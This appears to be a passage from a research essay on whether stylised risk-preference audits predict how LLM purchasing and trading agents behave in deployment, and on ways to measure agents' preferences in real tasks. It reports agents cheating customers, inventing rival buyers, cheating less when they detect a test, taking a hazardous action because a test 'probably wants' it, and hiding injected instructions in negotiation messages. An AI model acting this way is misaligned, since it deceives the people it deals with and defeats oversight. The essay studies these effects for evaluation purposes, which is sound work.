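With positions of size L, a return of 20% could come from L = 1 and a skill of 20%, from L = 4 and a skill of 5%, or from L = 4, no skill and 5% of luck. The trading record shows the size of the positions, but separating skill from luck takes a long time. If skill earns 0.1% a day and luck has a daily standard deviation of 3%, the standard error of the average return after n independent days is 3%/√n. Skill exceeds two standard errors only after (2 × 3/0.1)² = 3,600 days. Larger positions do not help, because they multiply skill and luck equally. Alpha Arena lasted 16 days and gave each model one account.

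*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) compared the models in the contest with simulated traders that traded at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. Halfway through, the best model had more than doubled its money. A random trader would have done as well about 10% of the time, and at least one of six independent random traders would have done so 47% of the time. By the end, Ross saw no sign that any of the models had done better than random trading.

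Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, measured the effect of luck more directly. They ran pairs of agents with identical instructions but schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 while the other gained $21. In two other pairs, one agent gained $17 while the other lost $38, and one gained $9 while the other lost $75.

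A trading agent's profit may not come from its model's decisions. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated-money account gained 34.5% in less than six months, while a fund that tracks the American stock market gained 14.4%. During that time, the account ran on fixed fallback rules that its developers had written.

The choice of market can also change which models look cautious. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 of real money each to bet on future events, such as election results and the weather. On the exchange Kalshi, where the models could choose only from a fixed list of markets, they lost an average of 22.6% in 57 days. On Polymarket, where they could search for bets themselves, they lost an average of 1.1%, although they traded there for only four weeks. In a three-day trial with simulated money, the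 newer Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi but gained 6% on Polymarket. Judged on Kalshi alone, it would have seemed extremely risk averse. The software also stopped agents from borrowing or putting more than 15% of their account into one market, so a model willing to take larger risks could not have done so.

Other live tests used only simulated money. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran several models inside four kinds of trading software for two months. Changing the software affected the results more than changing the model did. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that could explain finance well did not necessarily trade profitably.

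### From pre-launch tests to real money

The closest published example of a test followed by real trades comes from DX Terminal Pro, which Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with their users' real money. All ran on the same Qwen model. Users could write a strategy in words and set five sliders from 1 to 5 for choices such as how often to trade, how much to spend and how risky the tokens should be. The scaffold turned these settings into instructions.

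Before the launch, Barton and colleagues replayed 3,000 recorded situations to check whether the sliders worked. One version of the prompt gave the agents numerical guidance on how often to refrain from trading. With that version, agents at the highest activity setting traded in 8.3% of cases, compared with 10.7% at the middle setting. When the researchers replaced the numbers with comparative wording, higher settings again led to more trading.

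With real money, agents with higher activity settings still traded more often, from 2.8% of their turns at the lowest setting to 16.8% at the highest. The share of available money they spent on a trade rose from about 2% at the lowest setting to about 95% at the highest. The slider for risky tokens also shifted behavior in the intended direction.

This is encouraging evidence that a test can predict how agents' behaviour will rank when it uses the deployed instructions and realistic situations. But the researchers had revised the prompt 24 times to get the behaviour they wanted, so the live results were not an independent check of the test's predictions. Users also chose their own settings, and those who wanted active agents may have written different strategies. Most importantly, users assigned the agents' preferences with sliders, so the results do not show whether tests can predict how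 agents act on their default preferences.

Barton and colleagues also studied a later group of agents that traded cryptocurrency futures from June 2026, mostly with simulated money. How much the agents borrowed depended on their users' risk setting but not on market conditions. The typical position was $3,500 in the calmest sixth of trades and $5,000 in the most volatile sixth, where prices moved 5.7 times as much. The share of positions that the exchange closed by force also rose, from 0.7% to 4.3%. Under the formula for the best position size, a trader with constant risk aversion would need to expect a return about 46 times as high to justify the larger position. The agents more likely ignored volatility. A coin-flip audit would not reveal this problem because it tells the agent the risk outright.

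Some agents' choices may also be too unstable to predict. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded situations to three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. When the models had to trade and faced each situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of its bet in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90 to 95%. These changes were not necessarily mistakes, because the user's strategy often allowed several reasonable trades, but one trade by a Qwen agent would reveal very little about its preferences.

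No published study appears to have measured a model's default preferences in a stylised audit and compared them with the same model's trades in real goods or money. It is hard to make this comparison from existing results because none of the nine models in Mikaelson and colleagues' main audit traded in Alpha Arena, Prediction Arena or DX Terminal Pro. Their planned follow-up will test whether risk profiles predict other kinds of risky conduct, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored or breaking safety rules. None of the real-money tests described here involved commercial procurement, so the manufacturer would have to make the comparison with its own agent and orders.

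## Why choices in an audit and in deployment can differ

Without a direct comparison between audits and real markets, the case against relying on stylised audits rests partly on an argument. It runs as follows:

1. An agent's choices depend on its situation as well as its preferences. The situation includes its instructions, how hard the options are to find and assess, whether it thinks it is in a test, its past gains and losses, and its trading partners.
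2. Deployment changes these features.
3. Testers hold them fixed in a stylised audit.
4. Audit results therefore need not carry over to deployment.

There is good evidence that models' choices depend on the situation. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products such as a chef's knife. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade as when it presented it as a routine replacement. With no such cue, the models chose much as they did for a treat or an upgrade, so an audit without context would overestimate how often they pay extra for routine purchases. In both contexts, the ten models whose responses the researchers could analyse in detail favoured lower prices and higher quality, so their choices were not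 haphazard. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) likewise found that models' appetite for risk depended on the kind of gain or loss in the scenario.

Testers keep the situation fixed to isolate the preference. The models in Buchanan and Foster's audit, for example, could reply only with A or B, whereas a purchasing agent might search catalogues and write to several suppliers before ordering.

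The argument shows only that audit results might not predict choices in deployment. An audit's ranking of models can fail only if deployment changes some models' choices more than others'.

### Instructions against defaults

A principal's goal can override a model's default preference. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play sellers who know better than their customers what treatment a problem needs, as car mechanics often do. The sellers could cheat by doing too little work, doing too much, or charging for work they had not done. Sellers given no objective tended to cheat when they could, as did sellers told to pursue their own interest. In single-round markets, sellers told to care about equality or everyone's total payoff almost never cheated. A test of the model's default preference would have predicted their behavior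 poorly.

Instructions also differ between people who want the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) asked participants to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so a deal created $4,000 for them to divide. Participants earned more when their agents captured more of it, and they could rehearse the negotiation as often as they liked. Their own attitudes to risk should therefore have made no difference.

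Imas and colleagues found that participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, and a numerical representation of their prompts explained 63%. The agents had no information about those characteristics, so any influence must have come through the instructions. If the agents had been neutral tools, only the randomness in the model's replies would have made results vary. Instead, results varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated for themselves. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that the study used a fixed model. The percentages therefore do not measure how much the choice of model matters, although the researchers report that better models made little difference.

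In Project Deal, by contrast, requests for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect, perhaps because Anthropic drew up the agents' instructions from short interviews.

But instructions leave gaps, and Imas and colleagues themselves compare a prompt to an incomplete contract. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) add that an agent never observes its user's preferences directly and has to infer them from prompts, past behaviour and similar clues. Suppose the manufacturer writes "keep costs low, but never let the factory stop". Read literally, this would justify paying any price to reduce the chance of a stoppage from 2% to 1%. The agent has to decide the most it will pay, and its default preference will influence that limit.

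A principal can also change an agent's behaviour by staying involved after writing the instructions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult a user, played by another AI model, who also had to approve the deal. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared, so it must have come from what the user told the agent.

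The user's presence also made the agents about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, for example by inventing rival buyers. This happened even when the user sent only stock replies, and it did not improve the agents' results.

The increase in earnings ranged from 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, which was too small to distinguish from chance, to 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A test without a user could therefore rank these models differently from a test with one.

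### Skill mistaken for preference

An agent that overlooks a cheap but risky supplier can look risk averse. The manufacturer's two offers were a fixed discount of $8,500 and an even chance of $20,000 or nothing, which is worth $10,000 on average. Suppose the agent chooses the uncertain discount 90% of the time when it compares the two, but that offer is in an attachment it opens for only 40% of its orders. For the rest, it takes the fixed discount without knowing there is an alternative.

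The risky supplier then receives 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the orders. An observer who assumes that the agent always compared both offers would conclude that it usually prefers the fixed discount, which implies a risk premium of at least 15%. An agent that always compares both offers and dislikes risk could produce the same 36%.

If the risky supplier guaranteed its $20,000 discount, the thorough agent would almost always take it, but the careless one would still miss it in 60% of orders. A coin-flip audit puts both options in the prompt, so it would correctly show that the careless agent accepts risk, but it wouldn't predict the agent's orders.

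Poor judgement can also make an agent look bold. In one version of Erlei and Meub's market, customers can check which treatment they received. Half have a small problem and half a big one, and solving either is worth 10. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both. Suppose two sellers charge these prices:

| | Price of small treatment | Price of big treatment | Seller's profit on small | Seller's profit on big | Customer's average gain |
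|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Seller B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both sellers charge 5 on average, but Seller B profits only from small treatments, so it will give everybody one. Its customers pay 4 and have an even chance of a solution, for an average gain of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 they would get by leaving the market. Erlei and Meub found that the AI customers responded to how low prices were, not to the incentives those prices gave sellers. A customer that chose Seller B would either gain 6 or lose 4, so an observer might think it liked risk.

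Measures of fairness can also be affected by how well an agent judges quality. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents hired one another for jobs such as data analysis. Buyers had to pay half the agreed price and could withhold the rest after inspecting the work. They underpaid for 14% of adequate work. At least some of this underpayment seems to come from difficulty in judging the work rather than from greed. When work was poor but not a complete failure, payment had a correlation of only 0.16 with quality, and instructions to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce the payment problems.

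The audit's measurement of preference can still be right, but a forecast of an agent's orders also needs a measure of its skill. This is why Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and decision errors together. An operator who only wants to know how many orders a supplier will receive may not care whether they result from preferences or errors. The difference matters when the catalogue's layout changes, because an agent could appear to have lost its caution when it has only started to find every offer.

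### Evaluation awareness

Levitt and List argued that people behave better when they feel watched. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and they have become better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and agent tasks came from a test or from real use. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

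In 2025, Needham and co-authors reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, using different records. Both teams asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores measure how well models can recognise a test, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

Estimates of how often models recognise a test without being asked vary widely. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training in 2025. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Where their reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of episodes that required a single reply, but in only 6% of those where they acted step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that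 models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so such counts are minimums.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

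Test awareness seems to affect behaviour differently in different models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) strengthened and weakened test awareness inside several open models, and the effect on their safety behaviour varied. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, however, a model guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous action.

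peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed the prompt directly by adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line told the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

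Whether awareness makes a test misleading depends on both recognition and response. Let a be the share of test runs that a model takes for tests, and d the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let B₁ be how often it behaves in some way when it believes it is in a test, and B₀ how often when it does not. If nothing else differs, then

rate in tests − rate in deployment = (a − d)(B₁ − B₀)

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests. Suppose also that it cheats in 7% of runs when it thinks it is being tested (B₁) and 34% when it doesn't (B₀), as Fable 5.2's results might suggest. Testers would then see cheating in about 10% of runs and users in about 29%. With Fable 5.1's figures, the gap would be only about 3 percentage points. Even if a model recognised every test, there would be no gap if it behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being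 tested.

Most of this evidence concerns safety or cheating, where a model can easily guess which behaviour a tester would approve of. A choice between two discounts has no such obvious answer. In Mikaelson and colleagues' coin-flip task, mentioning a safety evaluation hardly changed most newer models' answers, but a bare coin flip already looks like a test, so the models may have assumed they were being tested even without the mention. A stronger check would vary whether an agent believes it is being tested while it makes a realistic purchase.

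Asking the model about the real situation may not help. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's separately stated judgement of harm often did not match its conduct.

### Feedback and market selection

In most audits, the AI makes each choice with no record of earlier ones, whereas a deployed agent often knows how its earlier choices turned out. Such knowledge affects how much risk people take. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes research showing that people take more risk after a loss on an investment they still hold, but less once they have settled the loss.

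AI traders' past gains also affect their decisions. Ouyang and Sui observed that their agents tended to sell shares that had gained value, and this tendency remained after the researchers accounted for the agents' own price forecasts. An audit that never mentions a purchase price cannot reveal it.

Feedback changes only some behavior. When Erlei and Meub extended their market from one round to 16, most customers learned to enter it as prices fell, but sellers without a stated objective kept cheating. A one-round test would therefore have predicted the sellers' conduct much better than the customers'.

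Other traders also respond to what an agent does. In the market experiments in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), each agent's decision moved the price and so influenced the others' next decisions. In Liu and colleagues' market, agents traded much less with other model families once they could see which family the other trader belonged to.

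Competition can change the typical preference in a market even if no agent changes its own. Suppose an operator tries out 100 trading agents, each equally likely to make or lose money. Half are cautious and gain or lose 5%, and half are bold and gain or lose 40%. About 25 bold agents will gain 40%, so if the operator keeps only the 25 most profitable agents, nearly all of them will be bold. An audit of the original 100 would greatly underestimate how much risk the remaining agents take.

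Liu and colleagues built this kind of selection into their market by removing the poorest agent and copying the richest every six rounds. When they replaced agents six times as often, the quality of the work and the agents' wealth both fell sharply.

An operator can address part of the problem by auditing the surviving agents again. The market as a whole may also be easier to predict than any one agent's choices. The rate of underpayment varied by only about two percentage points across repeated runs of Liu and colleagues' standard market.

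### Testing identical copies

Stylised audits hold the situation fixed, but other audits need not, and the argument against audits is weakest where it relies on this restriction. A developer can also test the complete agent, with the model, tools, memory and instructions it will have in deployment. The developer can run the same purchase hundreds of times from the same starting point and change one feature at a time. Economists cannot do this with people, who remember the previous round and may behave differently because of it.

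Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of a user by running each game 100 times per model in each condition. A tester can also control for an agent's history by giving every copy of the agent the same record of gains and losses. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) argues for simulating the entire market when testing an agent, because small changes to the trading rules made a meaningful difference to outcomes.

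Agents can also follow a procedure more regularly than people do. MIT Sloan describes a contest between AI agents in which the winner prepared for each of nearly 400 negotiations by analysing its goals and setting the point at which it would walk away. This regularity should make an agent's behaviour easier to predict from tests of the same configuration.

However, repetition cannot remove a fault that every copy shares, and an agent may still recognise a test that reproduces its working conditions imperfectly. The developer also cannot copy the people and agents that its agent will deal with. Another successful agent in the contest hid instructions in its messages that tricked its opponents into revealing private information. Rehearsing only against honest suppliers would not reveal a purchasing agent's weakness to this tactic, however many times the developer did it.

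## How to measure preferences in deployed tasks

The manufacturer can measure its agent's caution from how it chooses between suppliers while working with its real instructions, catalogue and tools, rather than infer it from a coin-flip test. It can randomise the offers the agent sees, replay past decisions with one fact changed, run the agent without placing its orders, randomly assign models or instructions to real orders, or estimate preferences from records of past orders. Engineers can also use the results to check a stylised audit.

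### Randomising the offers

When suppliers set their own terms, the cheapest supplier may also be the best known and the first in the list, so an agent's orders do not show which of these features it responded to. A tester can separate their effects by setting prices, delivery risks and list positions at random and recording what the agent buys. Market researchers do much the same in choice-based conjoint analysis. As *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes it, people choose among several products, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute adds to a product's value.

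For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online store that showed AI agents eight products at a time. They shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "sponsored" and "overall pick" at random. Three models from 2025 each made 3,700 to 4,000 purchases.

The researchers analysed the purchases with a conditional logit model, a random utility model for choices among several options. It gives each product a value

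V = a ln(price) + b(rating) + c ln(reviews) + label effects + position effects + product effect

The product effect covers features that stay the same, such as the brand. The softmax formula then turns these values into the probability of choosing each product on the page.

The coefficients can be converted into prices. For Claude Sonnet 4, a was −1.623, and the "overall pick" label added 1.060 to a product's value. A price rise cancels the label's effect if 1.623 × ln(new price / old price) = 1.060, so the new price is exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92 times the old one. A seller with the label could therefore charge 92% more and sell just as often as at the old price without it. The first three rows of the table show how each change affects a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

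| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection with "overall pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of selection with "sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance of selection with a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that cancels the "overall pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that cancels the higher rating | 35% | 67% | 28% |

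All three models favoured products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, but position also strongly affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An instruction to ignore position had little effect. If the manufacturer's catalogue always listed its most reliable supplier first, position bias could look like risk aversion. Shuffling the list would show whether the agent was responding to reliability or to position.

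Testers can also do this with existing websites. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) present software that alters a web page before the agent sees it. They used it in a simulated shop, where 17 models chose between pairs of products. In some trials, they gave both products the same rating and price and added a message such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of them. Thirty people also chose between the original pairs. Order, ratings, prices and messages each shifted people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, and some models' choices by more than 90.

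Randomising the offers shows what caused a choice, but the cause may not be a preference. An agent that never opens the delivery records will seem not to care about delays, so testers should also record which documents it opened. Randomising can produce implausible offers, such as a supplier that is the cheapest and never late, and these may make an agent suspect it is being tested. The conditional logit model assumes that adding a third offer leaves the odds between the first two unchanged, but the AI models in Buchanan and Foster's study often violated that assumption.

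### A choice model for two suppliers

Suppose Supplier A always delivers on time. Supplier B charges 80, but there is a 25% chance of a delay that costs the factory 60. B's expected cost is 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 95. If the agent will pay A up to 101, it gives up 6 to avoid the risk, a premium of 6/95, or 6.3%. (For costs, the premium is the sure cost minus the expected cost, so a positive figure still means risk aversion.)

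The engineers can find the figure of 101 by varying A's price. Suppose the agent chooses A in 77% of orders when A charges 95 and in 23% when A charges 107. The natural logarithms of the odds are 1.2 and −1.2. They fall by 2.4 as the price rises by 12, or 0.2 per unit, and reach zero halfway between the two prices. This gives the choice model

ln(odds of choosing A) = 0.2 × (101 − A's price)

A risk-neutral agent would choose each supplier equally often when A charged 95.

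The engineers cannot tell why this agent pays more by varying prices alone. It may dislike uncertainty and add 0.23 times the standard deviation of B's cost to the expected cost, which gives 95 + 0.23 × 26 ≈ 101. Or it may be risk neutral but believe that a delay costs 84 instead of 60, which also gives 80 + 0.25 × 84 = 101. The engineers can distinguish these explanations by also varying the chance of delay.

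| Chance of delay | B's expected cost | Most the agent pays A if it dislikes uncertainty | Most it pays if it thinks a delay costs 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 95 | 101 | 101 |
| 50% | 110 | 117 | 122 |
| 75% | 125 | 131 | 143 |
| 100% | 140 | 140 | 164 |

Offers with a certain delay are the most informative because they involve no risk. An agent that pays more than 140 to avoid one must be overestimating the cost of the delay. With enough varied offers, the engineers can estimate both effects together:

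ln(odds of choosing A) = κ(B's price + w × chance of delay + s × standard deviation of B's cost − A's price) + position effect

Here w is how much the agent dislikes a delay, s is how much it dislikes uncertainty, and κ is how closely its choices follow these preferences.

The agent may also overestimate the chance of delay. If it thinks the chance is 35%, B's expected cost is 80 + 0.35 × 60 = 101, so even a risk-neutral agent would pay up to 101 for A. Unless the offers state the odds, the engineers also need the agent's estimate, which they can get in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did.

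### Replaying a decision with one fact changed

If the ordering system stores the agent's full input for each order, the engineers can change one fact in that input and let the agent decide again. They might lower B's chance of delay from 25% to 10%, for example. This measures how that fact affects the agent's choice amid the distracting detail of a real order, which an invented scenario lacks.

The comparison needs a control, because an agent may choose differently even when nothing has changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reruns each decision both with and without a change. Suppose an agent that originally chose A chooses it again in 12 of 20 unchanged replays, but in only 5 of 20 replays with the lower risk. The change lowers A's share by 35 percentage points. Comparing the lower-risk replays only with the original choice would overstate the drop as 75 points.

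*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reduces this noise by reusing the random draws that produced the original choice, which are the Gumbel draws of the random utility model. Any difference in the agent's output must then come from the changed instruction. But the tester has to record the draws, which is usually impossible when another company runs the model.

Testers must also decide where to restart the agent. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of search results and lets the agent continue from there, so the deletion can affect later searches as well as the answer. If testers instead give the agent all the evidence up front, they may miss the effects on later searches.

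Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared agents that had to search for evidence with agents given all of it in full in the prompt, using small fictional worlds with known answers. In the search condition, the first search result supported either the wrong answer or the right one. Putting the wrong one first made Claude Opus 5 adopt the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When the evidence was all in the prompt, its order made no difference to either model.

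Opus 5 went wrong because it stopped searching too early. When the misleading document came first, it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the runs where it didn't open the correct document, but in none of the 58 runs where it did. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the wrong answer even after opening the correct document. A purchasing agent with either weakness could choose the wrong supplier whatever its attitude to risk, but the two weaknesses would need different fixes.

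Replays become less accurate when an agent has acted on the outside world. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a text record may not be enough to restore hidden information, undo irreversible operations or recreate services that have since changed. If the agent makes a lower offer in a replay than it did originally, nobody knows how the supplier would have replied. Engineers can stop the replay at the first changed message or simulate the supplier's answer, but the simulation may be wrong.

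### Predicting a long replay from a short one

Replaying long tasks for many models is expensive. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) tested whether a short version of a task could predict the results of a long one. AI agents read posts about remote work and then made six decisions for a company. In the short version, they read five posts that favoured either office work or remote work. In the long version, they read 45 different posts, of which 35 favoured one side and ten were neutral.

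Each decision scored 0 for the office-centred option, 1 for a mixed option and 2 for the remote-centred option. The effect is the average score after posts favouring the office minus the average score after posts favouring remote work. An effect of −1 means the posts moved the decision one full step in the direction they supported, and a positive effect means the decision moved the other way. The prediction was that the long version would have the same effect as the short one.

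Usman developed the method on four models and then tested it on three new ones, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. Each cell below shows the predicted effect, then the effect with 45 posts.

| Decision | LFM2.5 | Granite 4 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where staff work | 0.00 / 0.05 | −0.95 / −1.00 | −0.90 / −0.85 |
| Office investment | 0.20 / −0.30 | −0.25 / −0.55 | −0.65 / −0.85 |
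| Where to hire | 0.00 / −0.15 | −0.50 / −0.30 | −0.15 / −0.30 |
| How to judge performance | −0.45 / −0.60 | −0.80 / −0.90 | 0.05 / 0.35 |
| Exceptions to the policy | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.00 / −0.05 | 0.00 / −0.15 |
| Team design | −0.15 / 0.00 | −0.90 / −0.90 | −0.05 / −0.35 |

The predictions were off by 0.17 on average, and their rank correlation with the full effects was 0.855. Thirteen of the full effects were at least 0.20 in size, and the short version correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them. It predicted a size of at least 0.20 for only nine of the 13, but it never did so when the full effect was smaller than that. A large effect in the short version was therefore a reliable warning that one-sided evidence would sway the agent, but a small effect did not rule this out.

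A separate test of OpenAI's Codex agents showed that a forecast can get the ranking right but the level wrong. The rank correlation was 0.951, but the effects shrank with more posts. With five posts, GPT-5.6 Sol showed effects of 0.20 to 0.70 in size on all six decisions, but with 45 posts it showed none on four of them.

In both versions, the agents read artificial posts from the same collection in the same format. When Usman instead gave the seven open-weight models the 45 posts as a single file, the correlation with the short version was 0.63 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The study therefore supports using short replays within one task, but gives less support for applying the results to another task. It also measured how easily evidence sways an agent, not the agent's attitude to risk.

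### Running an agent without placing its orders

The manufacturer can also run the agent in what engineers often call shadow mode. Its human buyer continues to place orders while the agent receives the same requests and offers. The software records what the agent would have bought but blocks the agent's orders. This shows how the agent chooses between real offers without the manufacturer losing money on its mistakes.

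Anthropic ran three of Project Deal's four markets this way. Participants ranked their results in all four before learning which was real, so that knowing this could not influence their rankings.

When a human buyer places the actual orders, the situation gradually diverges from the one a purchasing agent would have created. Suppose the agent would have ordered 500 bearings on Monday, but the buyer ordered 100. On Tuesday, the agent sees that stock is low and tries to order more. If engineers add up the agent's two orders, they will greatly overestimate how much stock it would have held. They can instead treat each day as a separate decision, which tests single choices but not plans, or simulate the stock the agent would have had. Neither method shows how suppliers would respond to the agent's orders over time.

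A developer can use similar methods to test a new model before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, took conversations that people had held with an earlier OpenAI model and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 also rarely recognized its replayed conversations as tests. When asked, it classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations.

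Tasks that use tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A manufacturer could likewise give a simulated ordering system its real catalogue and past supplier replies.

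### Randomising models or instructions across live orders

To measure behaviour with real consequences, the manufacturer can randomly assign orders to different models or instructions. This is a natural field experiment in Harrison and List's terms if nothing in the agent's inputs marks it as a study. The manufacturer might give one group of orders to an agent with no instruction on how to trade off cost against risk, and another group to the same agent with an added instruction to minimise expected cost. The difference between the choices made for the two groups would show how far the agent's default preference departs from risk neutrality, provided the agent can follow the added instruction.

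The number of orders this takes depends on what the engineers measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two averages at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 16s²/d² orders, where s is the standard deviation within each group. If the cost of an order has a standard deviation of 26, as Supplier B's does, detecting a difference of 6 takes 16 × 26²/6², or about 300 orders in each group. Comparing how often agents choose each supplier takes far fewer orders. About 50 in each group would be enough to distinguish an agent that chooses A 77% of the time from one that chooses it 50%.

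Randomising which model is used, as Anthropic did with Opus and Haiku, shows which one gets better results, but not how much of the difference comes from preference and how much from skill. The engineers can separate the two by randomising the offers within each model's share of the orders.

The groups can also affect each other. If a supplier learns from one agent that the manufacturer accepts high prices, it may quote higher prices to the other agent too. The difference between the agents will then look smaller than it is. Assigning each supplier to only one agent reduces this problem, but the sample size is then the number of suppliers. A manufacturer with 12 suppliers has only 12 observations, however many orders it places.

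### Estimating preferences from transaction logs

The manufacturer may already have a log of thousands of past orders. If the log includes the offers the agent rejected, the engineers can fit the same choice model to it without running an experiment. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also uses models' choices to infer what they would pay, but it asked about hotel rooms and did not use a log of real purchases.

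The offers may have varied for reasons that also affect the choice. Suppose Supplier A charges 95 in quiet months and the agent chooses it for 40% of orders. In busy months, A charges 105, but the agent chooses it for 70% of orders because a delay would stop the factory. Engineers who fitted a model using only price would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers higher prices. They could correct this by adding stock levels to the model if the log contains them, but they couldn't correct for unrecorded factors, such as an urgent phone call.

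Logs also leave out offers the agent never found, and they may contain little variation in important terms. If A has always been more expensive and more reliable by the same amount, no analysis of the logs can show how the agent would respond if only price or only reliability changed. Logs are still a cheap way to identify which decisions are common and costly enough to justify an experiment.

### Checking an audit against behaviour in the task

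With measurements from the task in hand, the engineers can check whether a coin-flip audit would have predicted them. If they want to know whether the audit ranks models correctly, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many orders it places. Suppose the audit's premiums and the premiums in the task have a correlation r of 0.5 across nine models. The usual way to find the uncertainty is to convert r to

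z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = 0.549

which has a standard error of about 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.408. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.25 to 1.35, and converting these limits back gives a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.87. The audit could be an excellent guide or slightly worse than useless. With 50 models, the interval would be 0.26 to 0.68. Several versions of the same model are likely to behave alike, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

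If the engineers instead want to predict one agent's choices, they need many different purchasing scenarios. Running 20 scenarios 20 times each produces 400 choices, but choices in the same scenario tend to agree. If n is the number of scenarios, m the number of repetitions and ρ the correlation between choices within a scenario, the results are worth

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

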